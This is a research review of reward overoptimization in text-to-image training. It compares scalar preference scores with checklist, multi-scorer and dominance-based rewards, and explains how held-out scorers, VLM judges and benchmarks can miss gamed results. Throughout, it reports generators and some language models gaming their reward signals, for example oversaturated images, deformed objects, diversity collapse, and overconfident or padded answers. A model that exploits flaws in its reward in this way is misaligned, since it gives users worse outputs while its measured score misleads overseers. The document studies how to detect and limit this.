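# Do structured and multi-dimensional image rewards resist overoptimization better than scalar preference scores?

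## Image rewards and how training overoptimizes them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the model on large collections of captioned images. Many then train it further to increase a reward, which is a score that a separate model gives each picture. The reward stands in for human judgment because people cannot look at every image in a training run. It is an imperfect substitute, and a model trained on it for long enough can produce poor pictures that still score highly. One proposed remedy is to replace the single score with a structured reward, which combines several separate judgments.

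### How a generator turns noise into an image

Most generators in this field are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow matching models. Generation begins with random noise. A neural network takes the noisy image and the prompt and estimates the noise. The program removes part of that noise and repeats the process, and a picture emerges over tens of steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Training adds known noise to real images and penalizes the squared error in the network's estimate of that noise.

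Flow matching changes what the network predicts. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the noised image as a straight-line blend $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ of a real image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$. The network learns the direction from image to noise along that line, and generation follows it backwards. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) note that in both families, early steps set the global structure and late steps refine details. An ordinary reward model, however, needs a finished picture to score, or at least a prediction of one.

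### Learning a score from pairs of images

A scalar preference score is one number per image, learned from human choices between images for the same prompt. PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward are well-known examples. To build the last of these, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt and split the rankings into 136,892 pairs. The reward model $f_\theta$ takes a prompt $T$ and an image and returns a number. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

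$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f_\theta(T, x_w) - f_\theta(T, x_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x_w$ is the image people preferred, $x_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. If two images score equally, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the choices people made.

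This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, so no fixed point on the scale marks an image as acceptable. The loss also omits the reasons behind a choice. Xu and colleagues' annotators rated each image on its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking, but the loss uses only the ranking. The trained model agreed with human choices in 65.1% of test comparisons, about the rate at which annotators agreed with one another (65.3%). *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset, training a preference model on about five million votes from Arena, a platform where users compare the output of competing generators.

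### Three ways to train on a reward

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can compute the gradient of its score, meaning how the score would change with each pixel, and carry it back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, denoises to a randomly chosen late step, between 30 and 40 out of 40, predicts the final image from there, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. Xu and colleagues chose late steps because ImageReward's scores for such predictions were uniformly low up to about step 15 and reliably distinguished good images from bad only after about step 30. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, scores the real final image and sends the gradient back through the whole chain or only its last few steps. Using just the last step gave the most improvement for the computing time used.

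**Group-relative reinforcement learning.** This approach needs only the score, not its gradient, which makes it suitable for rewards such as an object count or a set of yes/no answers. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of images and gives each an advantage, its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

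Training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely. A flow model's usual sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so Liu and colleagues add some at every step to give the algorithm alternatives to compare. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the group comparison but needs only the finished images. It turns each relative score into a weight between 0 and 1, adds fresh noise to the image, and uses the ordinary denoising objective to pull the generator toward high-weight images and away from low-weight ones.

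Diffusion-DPO (Wallace and colleagues) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on preference pairs, each with a winning and a losing image. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains that the likelihood of an image under a diffusion model is intractable, so the method uses denoising error instead. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as $-\log\sigma(-\beta(\mathcal{L}^w - \mathcal{L}^l))$, where $\mathcal{L}^w$ and $\mathcal{L}^l$ measure how much worse the model denoises the winner and the loser than a frozen copy of itself does. This is the Bradley-Terry form again, with denoising performance as the score. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, it can fall even while both grow. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way, both errors tended to grow, but the margin still widened as intended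 because the error on losers grew faster.

### The proxy and the curve

The proxy reward is the score that training raises as a stand-in for human judgment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as $\Delta = r^{*} - \tilde{r}$, where $r^{*}$ is the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, is training that raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *GARDO* (2025), which requires that a generator that maximizes the proxy have a lower true reward than the reference model. The reference is usually the base model, which is the generator before reward training. A generator whose true quality has fallen well below its peak can still beat its base model, so the two definitions may classify the same training run differently.

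The typical curve comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted to make. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

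They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from where it started. Two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficient α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning (RL) formula, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, if the fit holds that far out. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores.

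Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall. A fall therefore implies either a more harmful kind of noise or errors that optimization can exploit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, both in theory and in language-model experiments, that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the KL divergence at which the gain levels off, but raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

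Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits language models trained directly on preference pairs, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Image generators show the same pattern. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on their own preference model and, separately, on PickScore. In both cases the reward kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined.

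### What overoptimized images look like

Overoptimization often does visible damage to images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores increasing while people find the images worse or notice undesirable patterns in them.

In descriptions of training on preference scores, colour and style tend to change first. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on the preference score HPS and got vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Clark and colleagues likewise found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to colourful, less photorealistic pictures. By contrast, one of Ban and colleagues' generators, trained on a preference score together with checklist rewards, replaced a requested storybook style with cinematic photorealism and added unrequested,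 garbled lettering.

Training on an image reward can strip the background from images. When Hong and colleagues used an object detector as the reward, scenes became simpler and centred on the requested objects. When Ban and colleagues penalized unrequested content on every prompt, they saw a background collapse into a flat white field. The preference score caused neither problem, so adding other kinds of judgment can create problems of its own.

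Hong and colleagues found deformed objects under every reward they tried, including HPS combined with the detector. Their examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The rewards barely penalize such faults. In 202 pairs of one clean and one visibly flawed image, HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 (53%), barely better than chance.

The last symptom is lost diversity, called diversity collapse when outputs converge on a few styles, layouts or faces. DRaFT training on an aesthetic score first improved the images and later produced near-copies of one high-scoring picture. In Flow-GRPO runs on PickScore without a penalty for drifting from the base model, different random seeds produced almost identical images. This loss is easy to miss because a reward model that scores images one at a time gives every copy of a picture the same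 score.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Structured rewards take several forms:

- Several scorers, each for a separate quality such as visual appeal or correct lettering, can replace or supplement the single score.
- A checklist or rubric breaks the judgment into explicit criteria or yes/no questions, which a VLM judge (a vision-language model that answers questions about an image) applies to each picture.
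- A generative or reasoning judge writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict.
- Region and step rewards attach scores to parts of the image or to individual denoising steps, where standard Flow-GRPO applies one final score to every step.

These can work alongside a preference score. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) recommends checklists for faithfulness to the prompt and Bradley-Terry scores for aesthetics.

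A structured reward resists overoptimization better than a scalar preference score if true quality peaks after more optimization, or if it drops less from its peak after the same amount of optimization. A higher peak alone does not show resistance, because training on a reward could produce better images at the peak and quality could still fall just as fast afterward.

Optimization pressure has no agreed unit. Training steps are not comparable across algorithms. DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. KL divergence is not comparable either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*n* sampling, and they advise against using it to compare methods. A penalty on KL divergence acted much like early stopping in their language models,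 but Liu and colleagues found that with images it preserved quality and diversity at a similar reward, though training took longer.

The most informative experiments therefore change only the reward and keep the generator, algorithm, penalty, prompts and length of training fixed. Even then, a structured reward may simply be harder to raise. Image quality would then start to decline after more training steps, even if the reward were no more resistant to gaming.

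## Why splitting a score might help, and when it cannot

A single score can hide a failure because strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. A picture with beautiful light and a six-fingered hand may score the same as a plain picture with no faults. Scoring the light and the hand separately exposes the fault, so training can act on it.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports a run trained only on CLIP, a score for how closely an image matches its text. The CLIP score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. A reward that included those two scores would have reflected the decline.

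Separate judges may also make different mistakes. If one overrates oversaturated colour, the image still needs good scores from the others. Separate scores are easier to inspect too, because a developer can see which criterion is falling while the rest rise.

It is less clear that scoring separate axes makes VLM judges more discerning. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in good generated images, such as a shadow pointing toward the light, and also made harmless edits. When four VLM judges gave one overall score, 46–55% of the flawed images scored the same as the originals. Scoring separate axes cut that to 33–47%, but the judges also changed their scores for more of the harmless edits, 40–57% instead of 32–45%. Averaged over the four judges, the share of images whose scores changed was 10.5 percentage points higher for flaws than for harmless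 edits with both methods, so separate axes made the judges more reactive but no better at telling the two apart. Some of the added reactions may come from the counting rule, because a change on any relevant axis counted as a reaction and more axes give more chances for one to change.

### A weighted sum is one number again

Most training methods need a single number per image, so a structured reward usually ends as a weighted sum:

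$$R = \sum_i w_i q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Ban and colleagues, for example, add three terms, each with a weight of 1. They also put a gate on one term and use a veto, which cancels a positive reward when a detector finds a known exploit.

Two images with the same total score count as equal, so a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Wang and colleagues call this "compression": a reward maps many different behaviours to the same score, and optimization moves toward the ones that reach it most easily. In a weighted sum, the policy (the generator in training) will raise whichever criterion yields the most reward for the least change, which may not be the one people care about most.

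An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Four criteria have equal weight, and the VLM judge is accurate on three of them. On the fourth, which checks for artifacts, it passes every clean image but also half of the flawed ones. The table gives the share of images that pass each criterion under two policies.

| Criterion (invented) | Honest, true | Honest, judged | Exploiting, true | Exploiting, judged |
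|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right colours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Right style | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No artifacts | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.8375 | 0.7875 | 0.875 |

The exploiting policy satisfies the prompt more often but leaves artifacts in 70% of its images. The check misses half of those, so the policy's judged artifact score is 0.65 instead of the true 0.30. This gives the policy a higher judged mean despite a lower true mean, so training on the sum would lower true quality. A developer who logged the criteria separately would at least see the artifact score drop from 0.95 to 0.65 as the total rose.

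A better check would fix this. The exploiting policy gains 0.45 in total on the first three criteria and loses 0.60 times the check's catch rate on the fourth, so the sum ranks the honest policy higher only if the check catches more than 75% of flawed images. Giving the artifact criterion more than 1.5 times the weight of each of the others would also work, but the developer would have to know in advance which criterion needed protection.

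False alarms weaken a check as much as misses do. In this arithmetic, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate has to exceed 0.75. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 VLMs could tell if an image contained a visible artifact, using 475 flawed generated images and 356 real photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 99% of the flawed images but also half of the photographs, a difference of 0.50, the same as for the invented check. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 48% of the flawed images and none of the photographs, a difference of 0.48. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 83% and 7%, a difference of 0.77, which would be just enough. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, flagged only 0.4% of the flawed images. Newer judges may do better, and false alarm rates on clean generated images could differ from those on photographs.

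Rescaling the criteria before adding them can improve the balance between them. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) normalizes each reward separately instead of normalizing the total. When the generator trained on legible lettering, colour and PickScore, this method produced better lettering and colour scores than an ordinary sum did with any of four weights on PickScore. The comparison used the same kinds of score that the generator trained on, so it is evidence of a better trade-off but little evidence about whether the generator gamed the scores.

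Another approach isolates the feature that training exploits and removes it from the reward. *ODIN* (2024) did this for language models, whose answers tend to grow longer under reward training without improving. Its reward model has two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other not to, and only the second is used as the reward.

Correcting for one such quality can lead the model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty, a simpler fix than the one in *ODIN*. At the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also became more confident in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy where it started. The paper also surveys 30 published fixes for reward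 biases, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. In image generation, a penalty on saturated colour could similarly drive the generator toward some other superficial effect.

### Refusing to trade one criterion for another

The dominance rule avoids adding criteria together. It counts image $a$ as better than image $b$ only if $a$ is at least as good on every dimension and strictly better on at least one:

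$$a \succ b \iff q_i(a) \ge q_i(b)\ \text{for all } i, \ \text{and}\ q_j(a) > q_j(b)\ \text{for some } j$$

VisionReward, a learned checklist reward, uses this rule to select training pairs.

Suppose each policy's averages in the invented example describe one candidate. The exploiting candidate scores higher on three criteria, but its judged artifact score is 0.65 against the honest candidate's 0.95, so the rule does not count it as better. This would hold at any catch rate above zero, whereas the equal-weight sum needed a catch rate of 75%. The honest candidate does not count as better either, because it scores lower on the other three criteria. The rule therefore leaves the pair unranked and does not push training in either direction.

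If the artifact check instead passes every image, both candidates score 1 on it. The exploiting candidate scores higher on every other criterion, so it passes the dominance rule. It also wins under the sum, by 0.9625 to 0.85, and no choice of weights can reverse that. How the criteria are combined matters only when at least one of them penalizes the flaw.

Because the rule is cautious, it leaves some pairs of images unranked. If scores on different criteria were independent and never tied, one of two random images would dominate the other in one out of eight pairs with four criteria, and in one out of 512 with ten. Scores on real criteria often rise and fall together, which lets the rule rank more pairs, but a long checklist still leaves many unranked.

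*POCA* (2026), a method for images that contain written words, gets more signal from each group by using the images that no other image dominates as positive examples and the clearly poor trade-offs as negative ones. But this weakens the protection, because an image with the highest score on any one criterion is never dominated, however badly it scores on the rest. The positive set can therefore include an exploit.

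Results from *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* favour dominance over weighted sums, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of dominance. The method trains a generator toward the undominated score combinations found for each prompt. It improved all four scores at once for 17.1% of images, against 12.7% for an equal-weight sum. Ten annotators preferred its images to those from another weighted sum in 80% of comparisons. But the method also uses GPT-4o to detect scorers that training has begun to exploit, then drops them and returns to an earlier checkpoint, which could account for much of the gain. The annotators preferred its images in only 61% of comparisons with a generator trained only on HP, the scorer that best predicted human choices. This suggests that adding weaker scorers to a sum may be worse than using the best one alone.

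### When judges make the same mistakes

Averaging several judges removes the errors on which they differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the variance of the average error of $J$ judges, which simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is each judge's error variance and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With independent errors, nine judges cut the variance to a ninth. With correlated errors, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many judges take part.

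Measured correlations between judges' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

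Both studies used text and had several models answer the same question. With a checklist, one model more often answers all the questions, so its answers about hands, shadows and lettering depend on the same visual features. If those features don't capture a defect, every item on the list could miss it.

Shared errors are also hard to detect from the scores themselves. If every judge gives glossy images an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and gloss really were worth a point. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, judges' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error that all the judges share. Inspecting separate criteria therefore helps only with flaws that change the score on at least one criterion.

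A model can learn to exploit these shared errors during training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking in language models, and that groups whose members differed from pretraining onward did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators at first got better at mathematics problems. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

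### Why scoring images one at a time misses diversity

Diversity belongs to a set of images, so a reward $r(x)$ that scores each image by itself cannot register its loss. For a generator whose images follow a distribution $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] \le \max_x r(x)$$

and a generator reaches the maximum by always producing the top-scoring image for the prompt. More criteria, finer regions or scores for each denoising step change what $r$ measures, but the argument still holds. The dominance rule does not help either, because identical images tie on every criterion.

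A KL divergence penalty can protect variety because it depends on the whole distribution of outputs, but it also preserves the base model's faults by keeping the generator close to that model.

The alternative is to reward sets of images. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A pretrained network converts each image into numerical features, and FID compares the averages and spread of those features in the two sets. A lower FID is better, and a set of near-copies gets a worse one because its features have too little spread.

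FID usually takes about 50,000 images, and one score for all of them would give training almost no guidance. Li and colleagues instead generate a reference set of 5,000 images, replace 50 at random with new ones of the same classes, and recompute FID. They use the negative of this FID as the reward for the 50 new images, so training favours the replacements that lower FID most. The current generator rebuilds the reference set every 10 steps.

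On ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, 450 steps of training on FID improved it from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same generator on ImageReward until the score levelled off worsened FID to 34.26, reduced variety and filled images with rainbow patterns. Comparing the two by FID favours the method that trained on it, but FID training also improved a similar distance, computed with a different network's features, from 230 to 165. The evidence on diversity is mixed. Coverage and recall both measure how much of the real images' variety the generator reproduces, but coverage rose by 2.9% while recall fell by 3.5%.

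This reward gives all 50 replacements the same score, so a bad image in a good batch is rewarded as much as the good ones. Li and colleagues tested the method only on generators that take a class label such as "lion" or "balloon". A text-to-image model would need a reference set suited to open-ended prompts, and they leave open how to build one.

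## How researchers tell improvement from a gamed reward

The proxy reward rises whether a generator is improving or gaming it, so researchers need a second measurement. They use other reward models, VLM judges, benchmarks, diversity measures and human ratings, but each of these can also make a gamed run look like progress.

### Held-out rewards

A held-out reward is a scorer that training did not use. If the proxy rises while the held-out reward falls, the generator has probably found a weakness in the proxy. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, average three held-out scorers into a "gold score" for image quality. They divide each scorer's result by its result for the base model, so the base model gets 1:

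$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k} \frac{s_k(\text{trained})}{s_k(\text{base})}, \qquad k \in \{\text{HPSv2, ImageReward, UnifiedReward}\}$$

Gao and colleagues trained the proxies in their language-model experiments on labels from the gold model, so the gold model's scores were the true reward by definition. The gold score here is itself made up of three other proxies.

The gold score catches some gaming but misses some. Flow-GRPO training on GenEval raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Training on PickScore raised the gold score to 1.16, even though the generator drew nearly the same face from every random seed and gave people distorted bodies.

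Related scorers make similar mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2 are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. If CLIP's features barely change when a torso is too long, neither scorer can penalize the error much. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this effect in language models. They used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and other reward models to score the pick. Those fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the first model overrated the pick, compared with those pretrained separately.

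The averaging also gives heavy weight to a percentage that means little. In the PickScore run, ImageReward rose 32%, from 1.06 to 1.40, and accounted for two thirds of the total gain. But a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, so adding 10 to every ImageReward score would leave the rankings unchanged while cutting the gold score from 1.16 to 1.07.

Reporting each scorer separately is safer and also shows where they disagree. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with Flow-GRPO. ImageReward rose from 1.67 to 1.70, while the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283 and GenEval fell from 0.66 to 0.52. If ImageReward had been the only held-out scorer, the run would have looked like a success.

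### Judges that resemble the reward

Many papers report a VLM-judged win rate, the share of prompts for which a VLM prefers the trained generator's image to another model's. A VLM can assess things that a preference score does not measure, but its judgments are weak evidence of improvement if the VLM is similar to the judge used in training.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how much it matters when an automatic judge resembles the system used to train the model or pick its images. The study compared two ways of getting correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first trained the model on GenEval's detector-based reward and took a single image, while the second drew 16 images from the base model and let a VLM pick one. People judged both images for each of 398 prompts. So did two automatic judges, a detector like the reward and a VLM like the picker, neither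 of which had been used in the training or the picking.

| Judge | Picked image correct | Trained generator correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector, similar to the reward | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM, similar to the picker | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Each automatic judge favoured the method that resembled it. The detector passed 90% of the trained generator's correct images but only 79% of the correct images picked by a VLM. The VLM judge passed 35% of the wrong picks but only 19% of the trained generator's wrong images. Because a VLM had already screened the picks, their remaining faults tended to be ones that VLMs miss. Two other judges, one from a different model family and one four times as large, were similarly lenient toward the wrong picks. Training against a VLM judge applies the same screening repeatedly, so other VLMs would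 probably overrate the resulting images too.

Bias between related models also appears outside image generation. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models write captions and score both their own and one another's. After adjusting for how strictly each model scored and how good its captions were, they found that every model favoured its own captions. Some also favoured captions from related models, which Koyama and colleagues attribute to shared components and training data.

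When *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced its Gemini judge with GPT-5.4, the top three image generators stayed the same and the next three changed places. This is some evidence that the rankings don't depend heavily on the choice of judge, but the comparison used released generators and did not test what happens after training against one of the judges.

Several precautions take little extra work. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a second VLM, from another developer, to answer the same questions as the benchmark's official judge. The paper also adds four yes/no questions about visual styles that the prompt did not request. The second judge can reveal wrong answers, and the added questions can reveal what the original list fails to cover.

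When a judge compares images, researchers can repeat the question with the images in a different order to see whether its choice changes. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found that this check separated a small VLM judge's good decisions from its bad ones. Checking for agreement with a weaker judge did not, because both judges tended to choose the image listed first.

Researchers can also check a judge against human answers. For *GenOlympiad* (2026), three annotators answered each of 365 questions about generated images, and the benchmark's full procedure matched the majority answer on 95.3% of them. On 117 questions that required detailed evidence from the image, asking the VLM directly matched the human answer only 68.4% of the time. Even a judge with high agreement may agree less with people on images from a generator trained on its scores, so the check needs to include those images.

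A VLM can be good at detecting reward hacking when it is given a description of the signs, which requires someone to have seen the failure before. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* gave GPT-4o a description of how images first deteriorate under each reward model. GPT-4o's judgments of whether reward hacking had begun matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples.

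### Benchmarks that repeat the rubric

A benchmark fixes the prompts and the scoring, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. It also fixes what counts as quality. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, test world knowledge with 1,000 prompts such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 on consistency with the intended meaning, realism and aesthetic quality, and the total is

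$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

An ugly, unrealistic image that is fully right ($C=2$, $R=A=0$) scores 0.70, while an attractive, realistic image that is only partly right ($C=1$, $R=A=2$) scores 0.65. This weighting suits a test of knowledge, but a generator could lose all its realism and beauty and still improve its score.

*TIIF-Bench* (2025) tests instruction following with 5,000 prompts at three levels of difficulty. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 600 prompts, each with a list of specific requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a yes or no and a written reason for every requirement. The score for each criterion is the share of its requirements that the images meet. The benchmark's ten main dimensions include actions, layout, grammar and text, but none directly covers deformed objects or loss of variety.

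A checklist reward measures much the same kind of thing as UniGenBench++. If a generator trained on a checklist reward does well on the benchmark, it has learned a real skill, which is meeting explicit requirements on new prompts. But the benchmark would not detect any other qualities the generator lost during training.

The judge may also be related to the reward. UniGenBench++ provides a downloadable judge, fine-tuned from UnifiedReward 2.0, that can replace Gemini. UnifiedReward is a family of reward models, so this judge is a poor check on a generator trained with one of them.

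GenEval may also be unreliable near the top of its scale. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval's evaluator had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190 (84%). If most remaining failures are the evaluator's mistakes, a generator can raise its score much further only by adapting to those mistakes. The audit covered only failed images, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

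### Measuring diversity

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure diversity collapse. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety, and each prompt asks for something specific, such as an elderly woman with arched eyebrows or a painting in the Rococo style. The four measures work as follows:

- Faces: a recognition network converts each face into 512 numbers. The Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. Despite its name, a lower score means more variety.
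- Styles: for each generated painting, the program finds the real painting closest to it in style. It counts how many different real paintings turn up as matches and estimates how many would turn up if the generator made unlimited images. Artistic Style Coverage is this estimate divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A generator stuck in one style keeps matching the same few.
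- Layouts: the generator draws several images for one prompt, and a detector puts a box around each requested object. For every two images, the program matches the boxes to make their total overlap as large as possible, then divides that total by the larger of the two object counts. The Spatial Dispersion Index is 1 minus the average result.
- Tones: the program measures each image's saturation, brightness and contrast. The Photographic Variance Score is the sum of their three standard deviations across the images.

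These measures count variety of any kind, including errors. Suppose two images each contain two boats, and the matched boxes overlap by 0.5 and 0.3. The images' similarity is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which gives a dispersion of 0.6. If the second image contains an extra boat, the similarity drops to 0.8/3 and the dispersion rises to 0.73, so drawing the wrong number of objects counts as variety. Random changes in brightness would also raise the tone score, whatever the prompt asked for.

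The layout measure is also the only one that compares images generated from the same prompt. A generator could produce the same face every time for a given description and still get a good face score. A test for collapse should therefore also compare faces and styles across random seeds for the same prompt.

### Why a spread of rewards is not variety

A simpler check is the variance of the proxy reward, since a collapsed generator should get the same score every time. RewardDance, for example, treats high variance late in training as a sign of resistance to hacking. But variance depends on the reward model as well as the images. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so variances from reward models with different scales are not comparable.

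The variance over a set of prompts has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}(r \mid c)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid c]\big)$$

The first part is the average variance in score among images for the same prompt $c$, and the second is the variance between the prompts' average scores. If a generator always returns the same picture for a given prompt, the first part is zero, but the second can remain large because some prompts score higher than others. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* found such differences between prompts when it scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts.

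Variance in reward scores within a prompt is more relevant but still an unreliable measure of image diversity. A photograph, a watercolour and a woodcut of the same scene could all score 0.9, while near-copies could score differently because the reward model is sensitive to small changes in contrast.

Group-relative training continues even when the scores in a group have low variance, because the advantage is calculated by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four nearly identical images with scores of 0.900, 0.901, 0.902 and 0.903 get the same advantages as four images with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Low variance within a group is useful mainly as a warning that the reward no longer separates the images clearly and that training may be amplifying noise.

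### Counting images that improve or decline on every score

Average scores can hide how many images got worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* therefore compares each image with a baseline image and applies the dominance rule to their scores on $K$ reward models. The Joint Domination Rate is the share of images that beat their baseline, and the Joint Collapse Rate is the share that lose to it:

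$$\text{JDR}_K = \frac{n_{\text{better}}}{N}, \qquad \text{JCR}_K = \frac{n_{\text{worse}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n_{\text{better}}$ is the number that dominate their baselines across the $K$ scores, and $n_{\text{worse}}$ is the number whose baselines dominate them. With four independent scorers and no real change in quality, both rates would be 1/16, or 6.25%, and correlated scorers would raise both.

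Average scores can rise even when more images get worse on every score than get better on every score. When the generator trained only on ICT, another learned scorer, three of the four averages rose, but 10.2% of its images got worse on all four scores and 7.7% got better on all four.

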